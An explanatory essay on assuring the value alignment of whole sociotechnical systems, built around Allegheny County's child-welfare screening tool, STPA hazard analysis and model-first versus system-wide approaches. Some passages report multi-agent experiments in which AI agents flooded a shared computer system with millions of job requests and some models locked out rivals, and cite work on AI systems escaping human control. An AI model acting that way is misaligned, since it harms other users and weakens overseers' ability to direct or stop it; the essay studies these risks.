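# Assuring the value alignment of whole sociotechnical systems: the open research questions

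## What it means to assure the values of a whole system

Value alignment is the degree to which behaviour or outcomes respect stated values such as fairness, safety or privacy. AI researchers mostly study it in single models, for example by asking whether a chatbot refuses a dangerous request or whether a scoring program treats two groups of applicants alike. But organisations use models alongside staff, rules and other software, and the whole system can violate a value that each part respects. Assuring the alignment of the whole system means producing evidence and argument that justify confidence in what it does to people.

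Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020) proposed a research agenda for this problem in *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, a short conference paper from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. They list five questions that need attention before anyone can assure whole systems. One of their cases is a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh.

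### The hotline

When someone calls Allegheny County to report that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, a call screener enters the details in the county's case management system and generates a risk score with one click. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which computes the score, went into use in August 2016. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the tool uses more than 100 factors to score each child from 1 to 20, drawing on records that include publicly funded mental health care and bookings in the county jail. The screener and supervisor see only the highest score of any child on the report, so if one child in a household scores 12 and another scores 16, they see 16. The screener makes a recommendation, and the supervisor decides whether the county will investigate.

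State law requires the county to investigate every report of child abuse, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024). Staff have discretion only over reports of a risk of harm, which include neglect, truancy and parental substance use. These made up 11,751 of the 15,768 reports in 2017. The software marks some high-scoring reports as "mandatory" investigations, but the supervisor can override this, and the county documents and reviews each override.

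Once the supervisor opens an investigation, a caseworker takes over. If the child is unsafe, a caseworker sets out within two hours, according to Allegheny County's *Report child abuse & neglect*. The county may then open a case and offer the family services, but only a judge can decide to place a child outside the home. In 2019 neither caseworkers nor the courts could see the score, though the department was reconsidering that rule.

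County documents differ on what the score estimates. Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes it as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. According to the more exact 2019 document, the developers predicted whether a child would enter a placement within two years of an investigation and, in the first version, whether someone would report the child again if the county did not investigate. The tool thus uses placement as a proxy for harm. The department defends this choice by arguing that placement is reasonably independent of the agency, because a judge orders it and every party has a lawyer. That may be so, but the judge is still part of the larger system that the score influences.

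### Systems, components and values

The *Roadmap on Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment and Governance in Sociotechnical Systems* (2024) traces the word "sociotechnical" to Trist and Bamforth's 1951 research on coal-mining labour. Osoba and colleagues use "sociotechnical system" to mean people, technical artifacts and their environment interacting in complex ways. An artifact is a built technical part, such as the hotline's risk model. *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* (Kudina and van de Poel, 2024) adds institutions, meaning social rules, whether written law or habit, rather than organisations. Any of these can be a component, so the hotline's components include the statute on abuse reports and the rule that hides the score from caseworkers, as well as the model.

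Rules can decide whether a fair artifact has fair effects. Kudina and van de Poel discuss a government agency that uses an algorithm to search for welfare fraud. Fairness depends partly on the algorithm, but fairness metrics conflict, and choosing among them requires knowing who is most exposed to a wrong decision. Even if the agency chooses well, the result still depends on three things outside the code: whether civil servants may depart from the algorithm's advice, whether the agency cares more about finding fraud or about avoiding false accusations, and whether a citizen can appeal to someone independent.

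A system also has to satisfy a portfolio of values, as Osoba and colleagues call it, and these can conflict. For example, a model may need more data about a minority to treat its members fairly, but collecting that data raises their privacy risk. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that more than one person's values count, and calls for technology that is aligned with a society and not merely with its operator. At the hotline, the operator is a county employee, and the child and parents never use the software.

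### Three objects of assurance

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, a process, documentation, a product or an organisation. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for such work, calls the thing being assessed the "object", which can be a product, a service, a person, an organisation or any combination of these. An audit gathers information about the object and evaluates how far it fulfils specified requirements, which somebody must define beforehand. The next step is attestation, which means issuing a statement that the object has met its requirements. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, uses the standard's term and cautions that such a statement carries no legal guarantee of its own. Gaia-X's *Certification*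 defines certification as attestation by a third party, meaning one that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the object as a user.

At the hotline an assessor could choose among three objects:

- The model. Does the score predict placement accurately, and equally well for black and white children?
- The model with its users. Do screeners and supervisors who see the score pick out the right reports to investigate?
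- The institution that uses both. Does the county treat families justly from the call to the courtroom, including the families it should have left alone?

A good answer about the model is useful evidence about the institution, but it leaves most of the institution unexamined.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, draw a similar division for programs that generate text, images or sound. They separate tests of capability, studies of people interacting with the system, and studies of its impact on society, the economy and the environment. For misinformation, a capability test can show that a model makes factual errors, an interaction study can examine whether people believe them, and an impact study can examine whether public trust in the media suffers. Their widest layer differs slightly from the institution in the list above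 because it covers an AI system's effects on its surroundings, whereas an assessor of the county would also have to judge conduct in which the software played no part.

The division is based on an older change in safety engineering. Engineers who dealt with hazardous materials in closed processes used to assess how each part of a plant could fail, then combine those assessments to judge the safety of the whole plant. Weidinger and colleagues, following the engineer Nancy Leveson, argue that this method fails where software and people interact freely, because their interactions also help determine whether harm occurs.

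### The complaint against single artifacts

Osoba and colleagues argued against two lines of work that were then prominent. The Moral Machine, an online experiment from MIT, collected the public's moral intuitions about isolated machines in contrived scenarios. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer people's values from their behavior, aimed to build those values into one machine at a time. Both left out the system around the machine. Osoba and colleagues argue that every artifact fills a role in some sociotechnical system and interacts with the rest of it in ways that are hard to predict, so even normatively perfect artifacts do not guarantee a normatively perfect system. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, a 2026 paper, makes the same point by stating that alignment does not generally compose.

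One counterexample is enough to show that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but it doesn't show how often good parts make a bad one. The paper's hotline example is also weaker than the claim. The model was more accurate than existing practice, which is much less than being perfect, and the authors were troubled that staff overrode it more often than seemed justified. Their other example, simulations in which apparently fair predictive policing sets off a runaway feedback loop, is closer to the claim.

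The complaint about research habits still holds, at least for generative AI. Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the evaluations known to them in October 2023 and found few that studied human interaction or systemic impact. Two years later, *Safe for Whom?* (2025) still described most safety evaluations as tests of isolated prompts and responses. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reports that when people do take part, they typically rate a model's output and are not themselves part of what the evaluators test. Even tests of the model alone may not reflect what ordinary users get. Benchmarks usually access the model through a programming interface that those users never see, and *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that the form of access and the availability of web search change the output. The complaint was always less fair for public-sector tools. Well before the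 RAND paper appeared, Allegheny County had commissioned two outside evaluations of its tool in use, one on how staff adopted it and one on its effects.

The paper acknowledges most of its limits. It is five pages long, including references. It draws mainly on fairness audits, building on RAND's earlier report *Algorithmic Equity*, which dealt with car insurance, recruiting and criminal justice, though it also mentions privacy and security. It covers only systems with a mission inside one institution, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) calls for a science of "ecosystem alignment" for a whole civilisation of interacting people and machines. It is also agnostic about which values a system should respect. This makes the approach usable by people of different convictions, but leaves out the requirements an auditor needs to audit against.

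### The decision pipeline

To study a whole institution, Osoba and colleagues propose using a decision pipeline, a simplified map of the points where the institution makes decisions about a case. Each node is a decision point, and each edge shows how one decision carries over into the next. The map can be coarse because its purpose is to help explain problems that people have already noticed.

Their worked example is criminal justice in the United States, with four stages at which officials already used scores.

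Before trial, a court decides whether to detain or release the defendant. The Public Safety Assessment, which its developers built on data from 1.5 million crimes in some 300 jurisdictions, supports this decision in three states and dozens of other localities. According to Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice*, the tool produces separate scores for the risk of a new conviction, of a new conviction for violence and of a failure to appear in court. A framework then turns the scores into recommended conditions of release, which the judge can disregard. So even this single node on the map includes an artifact (the tool), a rule (the framework) and a person (the judge).

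In 1994, Virginia introduced a sentencing instrument to steer the 25 per cent of offenders with the lowest risk away from prison. In 1999, it added another to identify those with the highest risk, and judges could then lengthen the sentences of high-risk sex offenders as much as threefold. Both instruments predicted risk, but the rules for using the scores made sentencing more lenient in the first case and harsher in the second.

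During treatment and rehabilitation, Pennsylvania sorts new prisoners into low, medium and high risk. Medium- and high-risk prisoners may have to complete further assessments and a treatment plan before the state considers them for parole. Parole is the stage where such methods have been used longest. In the first half of the twentieth century, Ernest Burgess and others drew up tables that used work history, marital status and breaches of prison rules to predict success on parole.

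One person can pass through all four stages and receive a score at each. An audit of the pretrial tool alone would not show whether its score later influences the person's sentence.

Osoba and colleagues list four uses for such a map. It shows where algorithms already assist decisions and where they usefully could, which depends on a clear goal, enough measurable data and tolerable consequences of error. It helps with tracking performance, because validating the whole system generally involves validating its parts. It supports accountability through credit assignment, which means working out how much each part contributed to a success or failure. It also helps officials plan corrections while a misalignment is under way. They concede that research programmes, including their own, often use the map only to pick out individual algorithms to audit.

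For the hotline, the pipeline runs from caller to screener, score, supervisor, investigation and court, but it also has loops. A family that the county screens out can come back through a new call, and the next score draws on the county's records of earlier contacts.

### Five questions

The research agenda is, in the authors' words, "a minimal selection".

1. What does a decision lose when it passes between a model and a person? The paper calls this the decision transition cost. Distrust, cultural aversion, professional discretion or a model that nobody can explain may each block or distort the message. In 2020 researchers had studied several of these causes separately, but had yet to turn that work into an account of how decision systems fail.

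2. How will the system change as people adapt to the model and to each other? Sociotechnical systems are complex adaptive systems, whose members adjust to one another so that the behaviour of the whole is hard to foresee. The question was open because the field lacked principled tools for simulating people and software together. The authors also assumed "relatively static artifacts", an assumption that Kudina and van de Poel drop when they count adaptive artificial agents among the building blocks, and dropping it makes the modelling harder.

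3. What should happen after a wrongful decision? Redress means correcting the decision and compensating those it harmed. It was open because designers tended to answer a faulty artifact with a more advanced one, and paid less attention to oversight and compensation around artifacts that would stay imperfect.

4. Could a regulator learn from outcomes how to regulate? The paper pictures a repeated game. Firms or agencies pursue their own goals; the regulator observes a quantity within its mandate, such as the fairness of outcomes, then imposes costs or rewards and observes again. The problem is to find a policy, a rule from observations to actions, that brings the population to the desired outcome, and the authors suggest reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) or control theory as the mathematics. This suits regulators who care about measurable results more than about correct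 procedure. It was open because regulators were visibly short of capacity, as the Boeing crisis of 2019 had shown, and the learning approach was still a sketch with no worked model.

5. Whose values should govern when the people affected disagree? Much alignment work assumed that one controlling value exists and that researchers can discover it. By 2020 there were sophisticated methods for aggregating preferences, fewer for getting people to report them truthfully, and far fewer for managing the compromises that people make when they negotiate.

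Some practical tasks are common to all five. At the hotline, somebody has to specify what fairness requires, including how many needless investigations are acceptable for each endangered child the county finds. Somebody also has to measure whether the county meets that requirement, although it never learns what a caseworker would have found in the homes nobody visited. Monitoring has to continue afterwards because the system changes. The county replaced the first version of its model in 2018, and its policies on which families to visit changed as well. If a child comes to harm after a supervisor has closed the report, attributing responsibility means weighing the caller's account, the score, the screener's recommendation, the supervisor's judgement and the rules that applied to them all.

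Certification would be the last step, and it is the least developed. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes technical standards for AI systems and for assuring them as still developing, and it does not cover the certification of AI products. A county agency, with its staff, statutes and courts, is much harder to define as an object of certification than a product is.

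## Align the model first, or engineer the whole system

Some people start with the model and expect law and management to deal with the rest, because a model is far easier to define than a county agency. It has a version number, a developer who can retrain it and a release date before which testers can examine it. Osoba and colleagues start with the system around the model. Each side accepts that the other's work is needed, but they disagree about where most failures come from, and so about how much a better model will achieve.

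### The case for starting with the model

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) divides the alignment problem by whose goals count. An AI system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The difference lies in externalities, which are effects on people who had no part in the decision.

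Two of their examples show the difference. Ted writes a program to screen résumés and leaves out race to avoid racial bias. The program picks up race anyway from names, addresses and schools, and repeats the bias in the old hiring data. This is a failure of direct alignment, since Ted did not get what he wanted. Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, finds that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and carries on. This is a failure of social alignment, since the model does what Mark asked.

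Better engineering could have helped Ted. Direct alignment requires an operator to work out what they want, convey it to the system and get the system to turn it into the right actions, and researchers can work on all three. No engineering would have helped with Mark, because he didn't want to change anything. Korinek and Balwit therefore look to social norms, laws, markets and technical architecture for social alignment. A social welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes by the welfare of everyone affected, could in principle define the target, but they expect only a partial ordering in practice, which leaves many pairs of outcomes unranked.

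Korinek and Balwit want both kinds of alignment. Proponents of the model-first view accept their division of labour and add that developers should get the model right first and governance should handle what remains.

One argument for aligning the model first rests on a claim in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. The document traces most foreseeable cases of unsafe or unhelpful AI to models with harmful values, too little knowledge of themselves or their situation, or too little wisdom to act well on good values and knowledge. If that is right, most of the work is in aligning the model. But the document gives no count of cases to support the claim, which covers only foreseeable cases and so leaves out the failures that systems engineers worry about most.

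Scale is another reason. When thousands of organisations use one model, they share its defects. Copies of a model can also behave alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 AI agents began building a game together, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. If one agent makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too. Sharing a model also makes repair efficient, because a developer who corrects the model corrects it everywhere.

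Model tests can also be repeated. A tester can put one scenario to a model a thousand times and then to its successor, but nobody can rerun a year of a family's life with a different score on the screen. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents such a test suite, which measures how well OpenAI's models follow the company's published specification of how they should behave. The suite covers as many of the specification's assertions as possible with a small number of scenarios, and OpenAI uses it to compare successive models.

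*The Challenge of Value Alignment* gives a more philosophical reason. An AI model makes choices across many situations, so developers can ask whether it would act with compassion in circumstances that nobody has tested. A hammer cannot respond to its surroundings, and a car can at most have a considerate design. Because a model can carry a richer set of values than these older artifacts, it is reasonable to build some values into it.

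### Two specifications, and what they leave out

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) is a current statement of the model-first method. The company trains its models towards the specification and evaluates them against it. The specification usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. It centres on a "chain of command" that settles conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on the model, and users. Developers and users have wide freedom to direct the model, but they cannot override a few hard rules against serious harm.

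Benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, but the company does not want its models to pursue it on their own initiative. A model that used its own view of the social good to decide which instructions to obey would put OpenAI in charge of everyone's morality. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, OpenAI's approach is direct alignment within limits. Anthropic relies more on the model itself to handle the social problem. Askell and colleagues prefer cultivated judgement to strict rules, and they want Claude to give weight to the interests of people who are not its users or operators. But they also rank support for human oversight above ethics in general, because training is imperfect and Claude's values might turn out to be wrong.

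Both companies concede limits. OpenAI says its specification describes only the model, while the product also includes memory, monitoring and policy enforcement. A model rarely has information about a user's full situation, what the user will do with an answer, or what safeguards exist elsewhere, so someone outside the model has to know these things.

On its multi-agent page, Anthropic goes further and accepts that individually harmless quirks might compound into bad outcomes for the whole system. In one experiment, agents had to share a computer system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second, and in one run they submitted 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Checking often is sensible for one agent but does serious harm when many do it. For agents' trouble in judging whom to trust, Anthropic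 draws a systems-engineering lesson from markets, courts and peer review, which do not make anyone a better judge of truth but change incentives so that others catch misplaced trust.

Tests of a model's alignment also have limits. In August 2026 Anthropic reported early success in using automated researchers to reduce alignment failures in models, but cautioned that its evaluations were only proxies for real-world misalignment. It also had not tested whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

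### The case for engineering the whole

Osoba and colleagues give two arguments for a systems perspective: it explains failures better, and it offers more ways to correct them.

Their evidence on explanation includes how often hotline staff overrode the model. The model would have scored well on an accuracy test, which would not have revealed this problem. Researchers were still investigating the causes of the overrides when they published their study of the hotline.

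Predictive policing is a clearer example. Suppose two districts have 100 burglaries each, but police patrol one twice as heavily and discover 20 burglaries there against 10 in the other. A model that learns from discovered crime will forecast twice as many burglaries for the heavily patrolled district, which is an accurate forecast of what police will find. If commanders then send extra patrols to that district, police discover still more there and the next forecast is more lopsided. Burglars in the two districts now face very different chances of discovery because of the earlier decision about where to look for crime. The simulations cited by Osoba and colleagues measured this kind of inequity.

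The fixes people consider depend on how they explain the problem. A developer who looks only at the model can adjust it, but a police department that sees how patrols and crime data influence each other can also change how it allocates patrols, or stop using discovered crime as a measure of how much crime occurs.

Both examples explain problems that someone had already noticed. An agency would rather find them beforehand, which is the aim of system safety, the branch of engineering associated with Leveson. It treats safety as a problem of control, in which accidents happen when the people, rules and machines that should keep a system within safe limits fail to do so. This can happen without any part breaking. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the idea to combinations of AI models, which may be hazardous even when every model operates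 exactly as its developers trained it to.

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, restates Leveson's lessons for AI. Besides the point that reliable parts do not guarantee a safe whole, they include:

- Probabilistic methods do not guarantee safety. Engineers need to state the conditions for safety and build controls that maintain them.
- Operator error is a product of the operator's environment. Designers, operators and the people affected need compatible ideas of how the system works.
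- Systems drift towards danger in use, so they need audits and other feedback after launch.

Dobbe's lessons are compatible with work on models, but not with treating a good model as sufficient. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) applies the same lessons to the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment of the risks of advanced AI. The paper welcomes the report's mention of system safety but objects to the narrowly technical idea of safety that dominates the discussion.

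### Working the method on the hotline

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns this theory into a four-step procedure. Researchers at MIT developed it, and engineers use it in aviation and other high-hazard industries. Analysts define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out the loss scenarios that could produce those actions. An illustrative analysis of the Allegheny hotline, based on the county's published procedures, might run as follows.

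A loss is an outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. *E-LENS* (2025), which applies STPA to AI ethics, includes losses of fairness, assets and reputation, so the method covers more than physical injury. For the hotline, losses would include serious harm to a child, a needless investigation of a family, and unequal treatment of families in similar circumstances.

A hazard is a state in which no loss has yet occurred but one could follow. One hazard is that a child is in danger at home and the county has closed the report. Another is that the county is investigating a family whose children are all safe. Analysts restate each hazard as a constraint: the county must not leave an endangered child without attention, and must not investigate safe families. No agency can satisfy both constraints perfectly, so the county still has to choose a trade-off.

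The next step is to draw the system's control structure, a hierarchy of controllers. Each controller acts on something below it and receives feedback about the result.

| Controller | Control action | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Department | Chooses the model, sets screening policy | Records of overrides, outside evaluations |
| Supervisor | Opens or closes a report | Highest score in the household, screener's recommendation, later calls |
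| Caseworker | Investigates, offers services | Conditions in the home, but not the score (as of 2019) |
| Judge | Orders a placement | Evidence from the parties, but not the score (as of 2019) |

This drawing resembles the decision pipeline but adds a right-hand column that shows how little a supervisor learns about closed reports. A later call may reveal a mistake, but the supervisor learns nothing if no call comes.

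**Unsafe control actions.** Analysts then take each control action and ask how it could lead to a hazard. There are four possibilities:

- The controller fails to act. A supervisor closes a neglect report although a child is in danger.
- The controller acts when it should not. A supervisor opens an investigation of a safe family.
- The controller acts at the wrong time. A supervisor opens the investigation only after the third call.
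- The controller stops too soon or carries on too long. A caseworker ends an investigation before seeing every child in the household.

**Loss scenarios.** Last, analysts ask why a controller would do such a thing. A supervisor might close a report on an endangered child for any of these reasons:

- Thin records. The tool draws on publicly funded services, so a family that pays for private care may leave few traces and receive a low score.
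- The wrong target. The tool predicts placement. A child may face a kind of harm that judges seldom answer with placement, in which case the score is low and, on its own terms, accurate.
- A misleading display. The call concerns a toddler, but the 16 on the screen belongs to her older brother. The supervisor finds nothing in the call to justify a 16 and disregards it.
- Lost trust. Several high scores have led to uneventful investigations, and the supervisor has begun to discount them.
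- No correction. The supervisor has closed many similar reports, has heard nothing more about them and has concluded that such families are fine.

An accuracy test might reveal the thin records, but it would be unlikely to reveal the wrong target, because it would also measure success by placement. It could not reveal the other three problems, which arise between the model and the supervisor or after the decision. A better model would do little to fix those three, but showing a separate score for each child would easily fix the misleading display.

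The missing feedback is harder to fix. The county could send caseworkers to a random sample of homes whose reports were closed, to learn what its screening misses. But it would then be investigating some families to gather statistics, which is one of the losses on the list.

### What the method adds, and what it costs

Several recent studies apply STPA to AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers situations in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. One of its constraints requires safeguards and oversight to match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. If they fall short, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model may do. Testing the model alone cannot show whether a system meets this constraint, because the danger depends on both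 the model and its safeguards. A more capable model could behave well on every test and still exceed what its safeguards can handle. At the hotline, the equivalent hazard would be running a new model with the threshold for mandatory investigations that officials had set for the old one.

AI can also improve control, so the systems view is not an argument for keeping models out of the system. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a tool that helps operators judge how hydrogen will spread. The paper recommends analyzing hazards early in design, when changes are cheap, and notes that AI can strengthen protection as well as introduce new hazards.

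*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot study at Google as evidence of STPA's practical benefit. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for the effort, but the study concerned the reliability of a software service, and the estimate is a judgement made in hindsight. A fairer trial for AI would have one team use model tests and another use STPA on the same system before launch, then count the later failures each team had predicted.

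The method has other weaknesses. It produces so much paperwork, even for small systems, that *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes giving some of the repetitive work to language models. STPA also doesn't estimate how often each scenario occurs. The five scenarios above could account for most of the hotline's mistakes or almost none, and only data from the county could settle which. The results also depend on the map, so an analyst who leaves out the caller will find no hazards in how people decide to call. *Systematic Hazard Analysis* argues that a systematic method is necessary for high confidence that no significant risk has been missed. That seems right, but using one doesn't guarantee such confidence.

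Developers of general-purpose models also object that they cannot draw a control structure for every business that uses their models, as the county can for itself. For much of OpenAI's work, then, a well-behaved model is the best protection it can offer to people whose circumstances it will never see. This is a good argument about what a developer should do first, but it doesn't help the county, which already has a model and has to decide what to do about its supervisors.

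### What a better model buys

The two views predict different results when only the model improves. Most of the improvement should reach the people affected if most failures start in the model, but much of it should be lost before it reaches them if failures arise mainly from interactions within the system.

Suppose a model advises supervisors whether to investigate each report, and a new model gives good advice on N reports that the old one got wrong. Supervisors follow good advice with frequency g and bad advice with frequency b. Under the old model, they decided N(1 − b) of these reports correctly by overriding the advice. Under the new one, they decide Ng correctly by following it. The gain in correct decisions is N(g + b − 1).

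If supervisors follow six in ten recommendations regardless of quality, 100 corrections to the model produce only 20 more correct decisions. If they follow every recommendation, all 100 corrections produce correct decisions, but the supervisors catch none of the model's errors. If they follow fewer than half, again regardless of quality, improving the model makes the county's decisions on these reports worse. The calculation assumes that supervisors would follow recommendations at the same rate after the model changes, which they probably would not.

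The evidence gives the model-first view some support in systems made up entirely of AI agents, which have no human supervisor. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents acted less ethically than single agents, but that the gap was much smaller with a newer model. When Anthropic gave three agents incompatible instructions, 98 per cent of runs with one recent model ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or not at all. Greater capability did not always help, since some of the strongest models often locked out their rivals before making peace, but changing only the model still changed the group's behaviour a great deal.

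These results may not carry over to the hotline, because retraining the model does not retrain the supervisors. The county came close to a direct test when it changed models in 2018, but its visiting policies changed too, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the new model's effect.

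## Design institutions and AI together

Institutions often introduce new policies and a new model in the same period, as Allegheny County did. Staff find that the old rules don't suit the new tool, and they adjust both. Proponents of a third view argue that people should deliberately design rules and models together, because both can embody values.

Like system safety engineers, these writers are interested in the whole system. But while an engineer using STPA starts by listing the losses to avoid, they start by listing the values the system ought to promote, then ask which of its parts would promote them.

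### When a system embodies a value

The philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel distinguishes three kinds of values that people conflate when they talk about a system's values. Intended values are the ones its designers had in mind. Realised values are the ones it achieves in use. Embodied values are the ones its designers built it to promote and that it does promote when people use it properly.

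An assessor needs the idea of embodied value because intended and realised values are poor evidence about a design. Designers can intend a value without building it in, and nobody can observe realised values until the system is running. Even then, results can be misleading. One fatal crash does not show that a self-driving car is unsafe, since the driver may have misused it or the circumstances may have been highly unusual.

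Van de Poel argues that a single artifact embodies a value only if its designers made it for that value and its use is conducive to the value because of how they made it. A sea dike meets these conditions for safety. A badly designed pacemaker does not meet them for well-being, because it fails to help the patient. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing, because nobody designed it for that. Without the design condition, every object would embody every use anyone could find for it.

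Under that condition, a recommender system that steadily pushes its users into echo chambers does not embody untruth if nobody intended the effect. Van de Poel answers that designers who know of a systematic harm acquire a duty to redesign the system, and that until they do, it fails to embody truth. This preserves the definition, but the distinction may make no difference to users in the echo chamber.

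His sociotechnical systems have up to five building blocks. The traditional three are technical artifacts, human agents and institutions. AI adds artificial agents, which act autonomously and adapt to their surroundings, and technical norms, the coded rules that govern artificial agents as institutions govern people. All of these except people can embody values. People are not designed, but they have values and can build them into things. They can also step outside their role and judge what the system is doing, so an operator may undermine a good design or make up for a bad one. Artificial agents may adapt in ways that stop them from serving the values their designers built in.

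The definition, applied strictly to a whole system, would require someone to have designed all of it, which seldom happens. Van de Poel therefore relaxes the definition so that a system embodies a value if the components people designed for that value make the system conducive to it. "Conducive" means that the value comes about when the people and artificial agents in the system follow its rules. Some components may have nothing to do with the value, and employees need not personally hold it.

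A reformer can sometimes give a system a new value by redesigning a few parts. Van de Poel thinks institutions are often the best place to start, because they shape how people deal with each other and with machines. For the same reason, he would look at technical norms in systems with artificial agents. He thinks researchers have concentrated too much on building ethics into the agents.

### The hotline under this test

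The hotline has three of the five blocks. Its risk model is an artifact, not an artificial agent, because it only computes a score for people to act on. The code that marks some investigations as "mandatory" instructs a supervisor, so it works as part of an institution. The hotline would have all five blocks if the county let a software agent close reports by itself within coded limits.

The condition about design is met for the safety of children, because the developers built the model to help find children at risk, and the mandatory mark exists so that the highest-scoring reports lead to a visit. The other condition concerns what happens when everyone follows the rules. It is hard to apply here because one of the rules lets the supervisor override the mark. A supervisor follows the rules whether they heed a correct warning or override it, but only heeding it protects the child.

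Van de Poel analyses rules with a grammar devised by Crawford and Ostrom. A complete rule specifies whom it applies to, what action it covers, whether they may, must or must not take that action, under what conditions, and what happens if they disobey. In this form, the hotline's rule would be that supervisors must open an investigation when the software marks a report as mandatory, unless they override it, in which case the county documents and reviews the decision. The rule lacks a condition for when an override is right. If supervisors have no such standard, nobody can work out whether following the rules keeps children safe.

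The result for fairness to families is more mixed. The rule that hid the score from caseworkers in 2019 was presumably meant to stop a high number from prejudicing the investigation. If so, it was designed for fairness and probably helps. But the model has less data on families who pay privately for care than on families who use public services. Unless another part of the system corrects for that, the hotline does not embody equal treatment of rich and poor, even if the county intends it to.

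The test also has a loophole. It assumes that people follow the rules, so a county could pass with rules that its staff cannot or will not follow, and blame every bad result on misuse. Van de Poel recognises that some institutions are "empty", meaning that hardly anyone obeys them, but he treats this as a reason why an embodied value may go unrealised. Leveson's followers would say that a rule is badly designed if busy supervisors predictably ignore it. They seem to be right, and an assessor using the test should ask what supervisors would actually do under a normal caseload.

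### Two versions from computer science

Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, define a system as ethical at a given time, from the point of view of a given set of values, if and only if its outcomes align with those values at that time. A county that protected children by luck would meet this definition, although it would fail van de Poel's test.

Chopra and Singh explain the change of focus using the example of Jean Valjean, the hero of *Les Misérables*, who steals a loaf of bread to feed his sister's family. They criticize the society that put him in this dilemma, whereas much writing on machine ethics considers what an agent facing it should do.

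In their scheme, stakeholders begin with values and agree on norms, which set out what each party must do, may do or has the power to change. In their example of a transport system of driverless cars, owners may not run a car without a certificate of roadworthiness. Manufacturers promise to install a device that disables an uncertified car after an hour, but the owner can override it by declaring an emergency. The device enforces part of the norm and people are responsible for the rest, much as with the county's mandatory mark. Norms never cover everything, however. For example, a manufacturer might listen to passengers' conversations to target advertisements, which would violate their privacy even if no norm yet forbade it.

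Chopra and Singh take an example from Bostrom and Yudkowsky in which a lender's algorithm ignores race yet increasingly rejects worthy black applicants. In one version, a regulator calls the lender to account, finds no negligence and no breach of the fair-lending norms, and clears it of blame. The regulator then rewrites the norms to close the loophole and requires lenders to monitor their outcomes and report every quarter. The lender must now change its algorithm or break the new norms. For Chopra and Singh, accountability means having to explain oneself to someone entitled to ask, so it starts this process even though nobody was at fault.

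This means governance has to continue after launch. It includes designing the norms, checking whether people follow them, and adapting them when outcomes drift from values. But the definition lacks detail. Chopra and Singh do not say how closely outcomes must match values to count as aligned, and two systems can each be ethical by their own values and unethical by the other's. Assessors also have to wait for outcomes, whereas they can at least begin van de Poel's test on paper.

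In *Addressing the Value Alignment Problem through Online Institutions*, Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues try both to embed values in a system and to assess whether the system is aligned with them. Their method, conscientious design, treats these as separate tasks. To make both manageable, they consider only online institutions such as Uber and Amazon, where people and software interact through an interface and only permitted actions take effect. The state of such an institution at any moment is a finite set of observable facts, so its designers can define the satisfaction of a value as a function of those facts.

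In *Design heuristics for ethical online institutions*, Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues use the example of an imaginary service called Easyrider, which sells train tickets through travel agencies. Passengers value flexibility, which the designers first interpret as being able to buy at the last minute. They then add ticket machines at the station and a norm that lets passengers buy or return tickets until five minutes before departure. Finally, they set a measurable target that more than 10 per cent of sales should be late purchases. The railway company wants an adequate return, which the designers interpret as carriages being between 60 and 80 per cent full. Designers can also promote a value by giving people information, for example with banners about the benefits of travelling by train.

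An outsider can check a figure of 10 per cent, which makes it more useful than a mission statement. But late purchases would also rise if the website kept failing in the evenings, so the service could meet the threshold while becoming less flexible. When stakeholders are dissatisfied with an assessment, Noriega and colleagues send them back through the earlier steps. They can then compromise by relaxing the thresholds, so a system can become aligned because the parties have agreed to expect less of it.

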